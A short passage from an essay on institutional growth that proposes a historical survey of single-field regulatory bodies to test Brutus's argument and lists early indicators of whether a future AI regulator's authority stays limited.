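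We could learn more from a broader historical survey than from these few cases. Narrow bodies that grew are now famous as governments, while many that stayed narrow or failed have been forgotten, so any list compiled from memory will be misleading. A researcher could collect every body since about 1800 that had direct authority over individuals in one field, including river commissions, fisheries bodies and agencies that several American states run jointly. For each, the researcher would count the matters it regulated at the start and thirty years later, and record whether it had its own revenue, its own court and an expiry date. If bodies with their own revenue grew no more than those that depended on contributions, Brutus would have been wrong about what drives growth.

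Early signs of whether an AI regulator's authority was staying limited would appear within a decade. They would include the share of its licences that go to companies that do not develop AI, how it spends its first surplus, and, most tellingly, how members respond to its first request to lower the threshold. If members debated such requests and sometimes refused them, as the Council did over coal in 1959, they would still be in control.
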